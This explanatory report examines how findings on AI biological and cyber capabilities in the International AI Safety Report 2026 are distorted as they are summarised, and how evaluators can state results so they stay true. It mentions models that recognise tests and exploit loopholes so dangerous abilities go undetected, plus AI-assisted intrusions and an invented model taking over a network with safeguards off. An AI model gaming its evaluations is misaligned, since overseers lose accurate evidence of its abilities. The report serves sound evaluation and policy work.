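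The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, though it sometimes comes close. At the end of the cyber section, Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers "must therefore strike a careful balance", then list what to encourage and what to limit.

Each section of the International AI Safety Report opens with a box of key points, followed by the detail, the gaps in the evidence and the challenges for policymakers. The front of the report has a three-page executive summary and a one-page list of developments since the last edition. There is also a separate summary for policymakers. In the body, an asterisk marks each reference that comes from an AI company. The key points and executive summary have no references, so someone who reads only those usually can't tell which findings developers made about their own models.

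### Two biological claims

The first claim comes from the Virology Capabilities Test. Bengio and colleagues write in the body of the report that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The key points replace o3's name with "a recent model". The executive summary omits the figure, and its closest reference to the finding is the phrase "expert-level laboratory instructions". If that phrase rests on the test, it describes a different ability, because the test didn't ask models to write instructions.

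A chart in the same section shows results on several biology and chemistry tests. According to its caption, the best models "approach or exceed" expert performance. In the key points, "AI systems" now "match or exceed" expert performance on many tests. Together, these small changes turn a result about the best models, some of which still scored below the experts, into one about AI systems in general.

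The second claim is that developers added safeguards because they could not exclude the possibility that their models would help novices make weapons. The report's body names three companies. The claim fits Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's "precautionary" decision on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. It fits Google DeepMind's case poorly, because Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning alert that the company had defined in advance. The alert was a positive finding about what the model knew.

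The executive summary merges the three decisions into one sentence about "multiple developers" and drops the word "meaningfully" before "assist", which the one-page list keeps. Without that word, the sentence would be true of almost any capable model, since even a good textbook could assist a novice a little. Otherwise the sentence is a fair summary. Unlike most press coverage, it gives the year, preserves the uncertainty and doesn't claim that any model can help a novice make a weapon.

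### Two cyber claims

The third claim is wrong by the time it reaches the executive summary. It comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA planted flaws in real open-source software, and seven teams built automated systems to find and repair them. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws. DARPA first said it had planted 70, which gives a detection rate of 77%, but later corrected the number to 63, which gives 86%.

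In the body of the report, Bengio and colleagues credit the 77% to "one AI system", but it was the combined result of all seven finalists. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research one of the teams used, correctly says they achieved it "collectively". If the seven systems found 54 different flaws between them, the best one found at least eight and at most 54. The combined total therefore shows only that the best system found between 13% and 86% of the 63 flaws.

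The key points add that finding 77% placed the agent "in the top 5% of over 400 (mostly human) teams". Only seven teams competed in DARPA's final, all with automated systems, so the ranking must come from a different contest. The key points leave out the body's useful warning about such rankings. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

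The International AI Safety Report's executive summary says that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". The 77% is a share of the flaws that DARPA had planted. Nobody could calculate such a percentage for all the vulnerabilities in real software, because nobody knows how many there are. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, out of an unknown total.

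The executive summary also lists the competition result under the heading "Malicious use", and mentions only that the systems found flaws. DARPA ran the competition to help defenders, and scored teams mainly on how quickly they could repair flaws. The systems repaired 43 of the planted flaws, and submitted repairs in 45 minutes on average. Finding flaws does help attackers, but an official deciding whether to restrict such tools should also know that they can repair most of the flaws they find.

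The fourth claim concerns how much of an attack AI can carry out by itself. The body of the report says that, according to one developer, an attacker used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion (Anthropic's espionage case of November 2025). The body also says that nobody had reported an AI system conducting a real attack from start to finish, and that models could not "reliably" complete long sequences of steps. The key points say of cyberattacks that AI systems "cannot yet execute them autonomously". Omitting "reliably" matters because an attacker may need only one success. The executive summary does not mention autonomy and reports only that criminal and state-associated groups are using AI.

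| Claim | Numbers | Hedges and conditions | Names | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and the virologists | 94% in the body and key points, none in the executive summary | The comparison with experts shrinks to "expert-level" | o3 becomes "a recent model", then disappears | None in any layer |
| Added safeguards | Three companies become "multiple developers" | "Precautionary" and "meaningfully" disappear | All companies and models disappear | 2025 survives |
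| Planted software flaws | 77% throughout | "Introduced by the competition organisers" becomes "present in real software" | DARPA disappears | None in any layer |
| Automated attacks | 80–90% in the body only | "Reliably" disappears from the key points, and the whole limit from the executive summary | The body already leaves the developer unnamed | November 2025 in the body only |

### How the wording moved between editions

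Bengio and colleagues decided that a yearly report was too slow for the field, so they published two shorter updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The October update covered capabilities and risks, and the November update covered safeguards (both Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, was quite firm about biology, citing "growing evidence" that AI was lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons "for both novices and experts". In an October update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems "could soon assist" people in developing biological weapons, and called the evidence "limited and contested". Yet the update's key points described AI as already "uplifting" biological threats. In February 2026 they wrote that AI "can" lower barriers of expertise, but that it was very uncertain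 how much this adds to the overall risk.

The evidence of ability grew stronger that year, with the virology test and the three companies' decisions. The change in wording from "lowering" in January to "could soon assist" in October therefore more likely reflects a stricter standard of evidence, or different drafting, than a drop in the danger. But an official who used the wording to track the danger might have concluded that it had receded.

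The October update's wording on the virology test was in one way better than the later version. It compared models with 94% of "tested" experts, which makes clear that the figure describes the people who took the test. But it attributed the result to "current language models" in general instead of o3. The update also described the DARPA flaws as "synthetic" and gave the share repaired, but the 2026 edition's summary left out both details. The update wrongly credited the DARPA result to a single system, and the 2026 edition repeated that error.

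The November version's discussion of safeguards left out the reference to novices. Bengio and colleagues wrote that three developers could not rule out misuse of their models "to help create biological weapons", which could equally mean helping experts. They named the companies in a footnote.

The wording on autonomous cyberattacks became firmer even as the evidence for it weakened. In October, the International AI Safety Report described "significant weaknesses" in AI systems' ability to carry out a full attack alone. Anthropic then reported the espionage campaign. Three months later, the report's key points stated that AI systems "cannot yet" carry out such an attack alone.

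### The evaluation gap and the other limits

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs on tests and how it performs in use. In the first chapter, they write that test results often seem to overstate a model's practical usefulness, because real tasks are more complicated. In the executive summary, they write that test results do "not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The summary's wording is better for an official concerned with misuse, because a test can overstate or understate risk.

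Besides leaked test questions and weak elicitation, the cyber section gives another reason a score can be misleading. The score can be too low if a person could easily get the model past the point where it fails. For example, a model that can do nine steps of a ten-step attack but always gets stuck on the fourth scores zero on a test of the complete attack. A criminal could still do the fourth step by hand and use the model for the other nine.

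For biological and chemical weapons, the International AI Safety Report names "translating demonstrated capabilities into risk estimates" as the main gap in the evidence. Studies of actual weapons development are rare and expensive, and they could break national security laws or weapons treaties, so researchers often test similar but harmless procedures instead. Developers publish their results in varying detail or withhold them. Most evaluations also test one tool at a time, whereas an attacker could combine several. For these reasons, the report concludes that it is unclear whether evaluations underestimate or overestimate risk.

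The biological paragraph of the executive summary omits that conclusion and mentions only the difficulty of assessing how far material barriers still hold people back. The general point about tests and risk appears later, under risk management, without mentioning biology. The one-page list includes only half of that point, warning that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities "could go undetected before deployment". Someone reading only that page would think that tests err only by missing dangers.

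The executive summary also omits every uplift study. In the body, Bengio and colleagues call the evidence "mixed". They cite one recent Anthropic study in which models without safeguards gave "substantial assistance" compared with the internet alone, and earlier studies that found small effects or none. They note that the earlier studies were small, with possibly unrepresentative participants, but give no sample size for Anthropic's study, which they call "real-world" although it used proxy tasks. Later in the section, they add that larger studies are needed.

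The International AI Safety Report also cites the virology test as evidence that AI can give more help than the internet alone, although nobody in that test used an AI model.

Because the executive summary omits these studies, an official who reads it learns that companies took precautions, but not what anyone measured. A company's decision to take precautions is at best indirect evidence of what a model can do, as the case of Claude Opus 4 showed.

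### Too alarmed or too cautious

People on both sides of the dispute over biological risk had some influence on the text. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the sceptical 2024 review of AI and biorisk, was in the writing group. Dan Hendrycks and Seth Donoughe, whose organisations made the virology test, were informal reviewers. The body of the report reports that some experts think chatbots make weapons development somewhat easier than the internet does, while others think equipment, materials and difficult procedures would still stop most novices.

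A sceptic could fairly object that the executive summary includes the companies' worries but omits the trials that found little or no effect. Someone more worried could object that it omits the study that found substantial assistance, and that "could not exclude" makes the danger sound remote. A sentence stating that the uplift studies disagree and that most were small would address both objections. The sceptic has the better case on cyber, because the 77% figure is the only number in that paragraph of the executive summary and makes one system look far more thorough than the evidence shows.

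### Outside versions

Others then shortened the text further. Fattahi wrote of "AI agents reaching the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions", but the result came from one agent in one competition. He also reported that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools had "misuse potential". The underlying study found *high* misuse potential in 23% of the best tools, and about three-fifths of those (14% of the best tools) were fully open source. Many useful biology tools have some potential for misuse, so the figure is hard to interpret without "high".

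Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), in *International AI safety report 2026*, stays much closer to the original. It repeats that the report makes no specific policy recommendations and, like the report, begins the findings with the continued improvement in capabilities. It lists four Australian organisations as "contributors", though the report thanks them as reviewers. It also gives the publication date as 3 February 2025, which is a year too early and only days after the first edition came out, so a reader could easily confuse the two editions' findings.

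The ministers who wrote forewords to the 2026 edition did not restate any biological or cyber finding. Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, wrote that gaps in the evidence "must be addressed alongside innovation" and that responsible openness of AI models is essential. Readers may mistake these recommendations for conclusions of the report.

### Findings that 2026 has overtaken

The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and its cyber section went out of date fastest. The statement that AI systems "cannot yet" carry out attacks autonomously was outdated within about two months, at least for undefended networks, when Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's 32-step cyber range. The claim that nobody had reported an autonomous attack in the real world stopped being true after the Hugging Face intrusion in July. The executive summary has stayed more accurate than the key points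 on this subject because it makes no claim about autonomy.

Two new studies of biological uplift appeared the same month as the report. Zhang and colleagues found a large gain, while the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was inconclusive, so the evidence is still "mixed", although the reasons are now clearer.

The sentence about safeguards is still true of 2025, but it is weaker than Anthropic's later decision to treat its leading models as able to help beginners with known weapons. The executive summary dates the sentence to 2025, so a careful reader can see that it might need updating. The key points instead make the same statement about "recent models".

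## How to restate a result so that it stays true

The executive summary of the *International AI Safety Report* misdescribed DARPA's competition by changing a few words. Anyone who shortens a result has to know which words they can cut without making it false. In an invented example, an evaluator switches off the safeguards on Model B and has it try to take over a simulated company network with no defenders. The model succeeds in 4 of 20 runs, compared with 12 of 20 attempts by professional security testers.

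### What published guidance asks for

The most detailed guidance is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) with 28 criteria for reporting question-set tests of chemical and biological ability. They say the criteria would be fairly easy to extend to cyber tests. If they were extended, a report on Model B would have to give the exact version, the active safeguards, the number of runs and the uncertainty, as well as who the professionals were, how long they had and what tools they could use. It would also have to state which scores would show that the model had or lacked the ability, whether the evaluator chose those scores before the test, and what evidence would have overturned the conclusion. Developers may leave out hazardous details if an independent body, such as a government institute, has seen them and vouches for them.

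*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or the results that would have changed its conclusion. Some omissions affected what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, using a version with one right answer per question. On SecureBio's harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The answer format would have misled an official who had heard that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

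STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can meet every criterion if the developer describes it fully. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly warns that completing a documentation checklist doesn't show that the evidence supports a particular decision.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) focuses on that inference. It argues that developers should publish the assumptions behind a safety claim and justify them to outside experts. For an existing model, the three main assumptions are that the evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, that a model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one, and that the evaluators have drawn out the model's ability. Suppose Model B had failed every run and its developer claimed that companies were safe from it. The second assumption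 would be false if the model could still get into a real company's systems with a stolen password.

Barnett and Thiergart say that when a developer can't justify the assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests, and regulators should halt development. They concede that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified. An official can accept the rule about conclusions without accepting the halt.

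Zhang argues that a result can't be reliably interpreted unless the evaluator names the attacker it is calibrated to. This is true of claims about risk. At a 20% success rate, a criminal group that can make ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success, while a group with time for only one has a 20% chance. But Zhang goes slightly too far in applying this to every result, because "4 of 20 runs" describes Model B's performance whoever might use it.

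Developers are often vague about attackers. Of the twelve safety policies Zhang surveyed in April 2026, five don't describe the attacker in a cyberattack. Even a defined term can mislead. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", which is probably more training than a minister would assume.

The series for policy readers from CSIS asks evaluators to state six things:

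- the harmful outcome and the point at which it becomes feasible
- the actor, and the resources that actor already has
- the obstacle that the model removes or weakens
- the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human work and physical constraints that remain
- whether the same ability also helps defenders

CSIS gives a good example of careful restatement. It reports that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. It then says this result concerns writing a protocol, not producing a virus.

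All four guides call for evaluators to explain how a test relates to a specific threat and to disclose its limits, but none covers what happens when someone else shortens the report. STREAM comes close, because it gives no credit for information that appears only in another document. A press release held to that rule would have to include the conditions attached to its claims. But the information required by STREAM's 28 criteria won't fit in a briefing note, and none of the guides specifies which details to keep when there is room for only three.

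A press officer who has no room for the conditions that give a number its meaning should leave out the number and make a narrower claim in words. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) followed a similar rule in *EvalSafetyGap*, a literature review of 373 studies. They recorded each result together with its conditions, which for an attack on a model included the attacker's access and the number of attempts. When a study didn't report the conditions, they kept only a narrower claim in words.

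### Model B in four versions

The technical finding might read:

> In March 2026, Model B (release of 1 March, refusals and filters off) took over a simulated 40-computer network with no active defenders in 4 of 20 runs (20%; 95% interval 6% to 44%). It started each run with an employee's login and a command line, and could use up to 10 million tokens. Of 20 professional testers with the same login and eight hours each, 12 succeeded (60%; 36% to 81%).

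Another evaluator would need everything here to repeat or challenge the test, so none of it should be cut. The professionals' lead is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but its size is very uncertain.

An official could get two sentences:

> In March 2026, Model B with its safeguards off took over an undefended simulated company network in 4 of 20 attempts, starting from an employee's login, while professional testers succeeded in 12 of 20. The test did not measure how the model would perform against active defenders or with its safeguards on.

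The writer can leave out the intervals because "4 of 20" already shows that the test was small. If the writer changed it to "20%", they would need to include the interval. The writer keeps the professionals' score because without it an official can't tell whether four successes is a poor result or an impressive one.

If the official asks "Is it dangerous?", the evaluator could answer:

> The version without safeguards can sometimes take over an undefended test network once inside, and nobody has tested it against a defended one.

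The word "sometimes" replaces the score and would be true at either end of the interval. The answer is neither "yes" nor "no" because the test doesn't support either.

A headline could be:

> AI model with safeguards off took over undefended test network in 4 of 20 tries

If that is too long, the writer should cut the score before cutting "undefended" or "test". The verb "broke into" would be wrong, because the model started with a login. "AI fails 80% of hacking tests" would also mislead, because there was only one task and an attacker can keep trying.

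| Detail | Technical finding | For an official | One-line answer | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no defenders | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Safeguards off | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Model's score | Keep, with interval | Keep as "4 of 20" | "Sometimes" is enough | May cut |
| Professionals' score | Keep, with interval | Keep | May cut | May cut |
| Employee's login | Keep | Keep | "Once inside" is enough | May cut, if the verb is right |
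| Model's name and date | Keep | Keep | May cut, if the question makes them clear | May cut, if the article gives them |
| Tools and token limit | Keep | May cut | May cut | May cut |

The last row would change if Model B had failed all 20 runs. A writer who reports that a model *can't* do something has to say how hard the evaluator tried to get the model to do it.

### What legal triggers and capability thresholds measure

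Lawmakers usually need a threshold that a model or company is either above or below. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify the models it covers. It also places more duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same two figures, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

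Computing power is fairly easy to check. A common approximation for the number of training operations is

6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above all three thresholds. Training it on half as many tokens takes 6 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold but below the two states'. The developer can calculate this before training begins, and an auditor can compare it with records of computer use. Revenue is even easier to determine because it appears in the company's accounts.

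Neither figure shows what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that better algorithms or improvements after training can produce dangerous abilities with no increase in training compute. Project Naptime's tools, for example, made GPT-4 Turbo far better at exploiting software flaws.

A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above 10²⁶ will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 may be ordinary by the standards of the time. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to reassess the definitions every year, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes.

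Both states count the computing power used for the original model and for later modifications. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes opponents of the bill, who argued that this could cover smaller companies that only adapt someone else's model. The revenue threshold exempts such companies from the heavier duties, but it would also exempt a small company that had built something dangerous.

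Developers' capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical level, describe the danger much more directly. But nobody can tell from a company's records whether a model has reached one. Someone has to run tests and judge the results, usually the company that wrote the threshold and wants to release the model.

Whether a compute threshold or a capability test is the better trigger depends on the duty it triggers. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a compute threshold flags 30 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. It misses 2 dangerous models and flags 22 harmless ones. If developers only have to publish a safety plan, flagging those 22 models imposes little burden. If they have to withhold the model, the burden is heavy, and a capability test would be worth the extra effort.

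Policymakers can also use computing power to decide which models need testing, then use the test results to decide what happens to those models. Illinois law already goes some way towards this. From January 2028, large developers there must publish and follow a framework for managing risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois also requires independent audits, which could make capability thresholds easier to verify if the auditors can see the test results.

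### A yes-or-no answer from a rule fixed beforehand

A conditional commitment sets a test, a level and a response before anyone sees the result. For Model B, it could read, "If the model with its safeguards off takes over the test network in at least 3 of 20 runs, we will limit its cyber functions to vetted customers." The model succeeded four times, so an official who has to give a one-word answer can say "yes", meaning that the model reached the level at which the developer must limit access. That answer is true whatever the chance of a real attack. NTIA's 2024 scheme for open weights had the same structure.

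Choosing the level requires judging which mistake would be worse. The table gives the chance that a model would trigger each of two rules.

| Model's true success rate | At least 1 success in 20 runs | At least 3 successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 8% |
| 10% | 88% | 32% |
| 20% | 99% | 79% |
| 30% | over 99% | 96% |

The stricter, one-success rule suits cases where even a 5% success rate is worrying because attackers can try repeatedly. The looser rule causes fewer unnecessary restrictions but would miss about two-thirds of the models with a 10% success rate. An official can choose between the rules without knowing Model B's exact success rate. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* supports this approach, arguing that the evidence required should depend on how severe and reversible an error would be, and on the alternatives.

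The developer has to set the level beforehand because someone who writes the rule afterwards can make almost any result pass or fail. A company that had seen four successes and wanted to release Model B could decide that five was the worrying number, or that the model would be dangerous only if it matched the professionals. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers to say whether they registered their criteria in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

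A "no" answer needs more care. If Model B had succeeded only twice, it would have stayed below the level, but its true success rate could still have been as high as 32%. The official could then say that the model did not reach the level, but not that it isn't dangerous.

A "no" is more reassuring when the test is easy, because a model that fails something easy will probably fail something much harder. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a score below 60% on an easy multiple-choice test is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, while a higher score only means that more testing is needed. An undefended network is easier to take over than a defended one, so repeated failures by Model B on an undefended network, with good elicitation, would be stronger evidence about its threat to well-defended companies than its four successes are.

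Conditional commitments also depend on someone keeping them. Zhang notes that developers' safety policies have this if-then form, but that their effectiveness is largely untested and that they may not hold under pressure. Anthropic has already changed the wording of its threshold for new biological weapons. Before relying on a "yes" or "no", an official should ask who can change the rule and whether they would have to announce the change.

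### Whether officials will drop the qualifications anyway

One objection is that busy officials will cut any qualification, however carefully worded. There seems to be no study of how often they do, but in April 2026 two British ministers turned UK AISI's estimate for the length of cyber tasks into a statement about "frontier model capabilities". If officials usually do this, evaluators may be wasting their time on careful wording.

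But some wordings are much easier to damage than others. Compare these two sentences:

> Model B took over a company network, although the network was simulated and had no defenders.

> Model B took over an undefended simulated network.

The first sentence becomes false if someone cuts it off at the comma. The second has no convenient place to cut, so anyone who wants a stronger claim has to rewrite it. Evaluators can check their own sentences by deleting everything outside the main clause and seeing whether the rest is still true.

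Some anecdotal evidence supports this. UK AISI described the systems that Claude Mythos Preview could attack as "weakly defended", and The Decoder kept those words in its headline. Neither the ministers' letter nor Ofcom's included the institute's separate caveat about the lack of active defenders.

A main clause has room for only two or three conditions, so the writer has to choose the ones that would change the reader's decision. For a bank supervisor, the most important word about Model B is probably "undefended". A company deciding whether to buy the public version needs to know that the safeguards were off.

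Evaluators can also write the one-line answer and the headline themselves and publish them with the technical report. An official in a hurry would then have something accurate to copy. If a minister still announced that Model B could take over company networks, the evaluator could point to the published sentence and ask for a correction.
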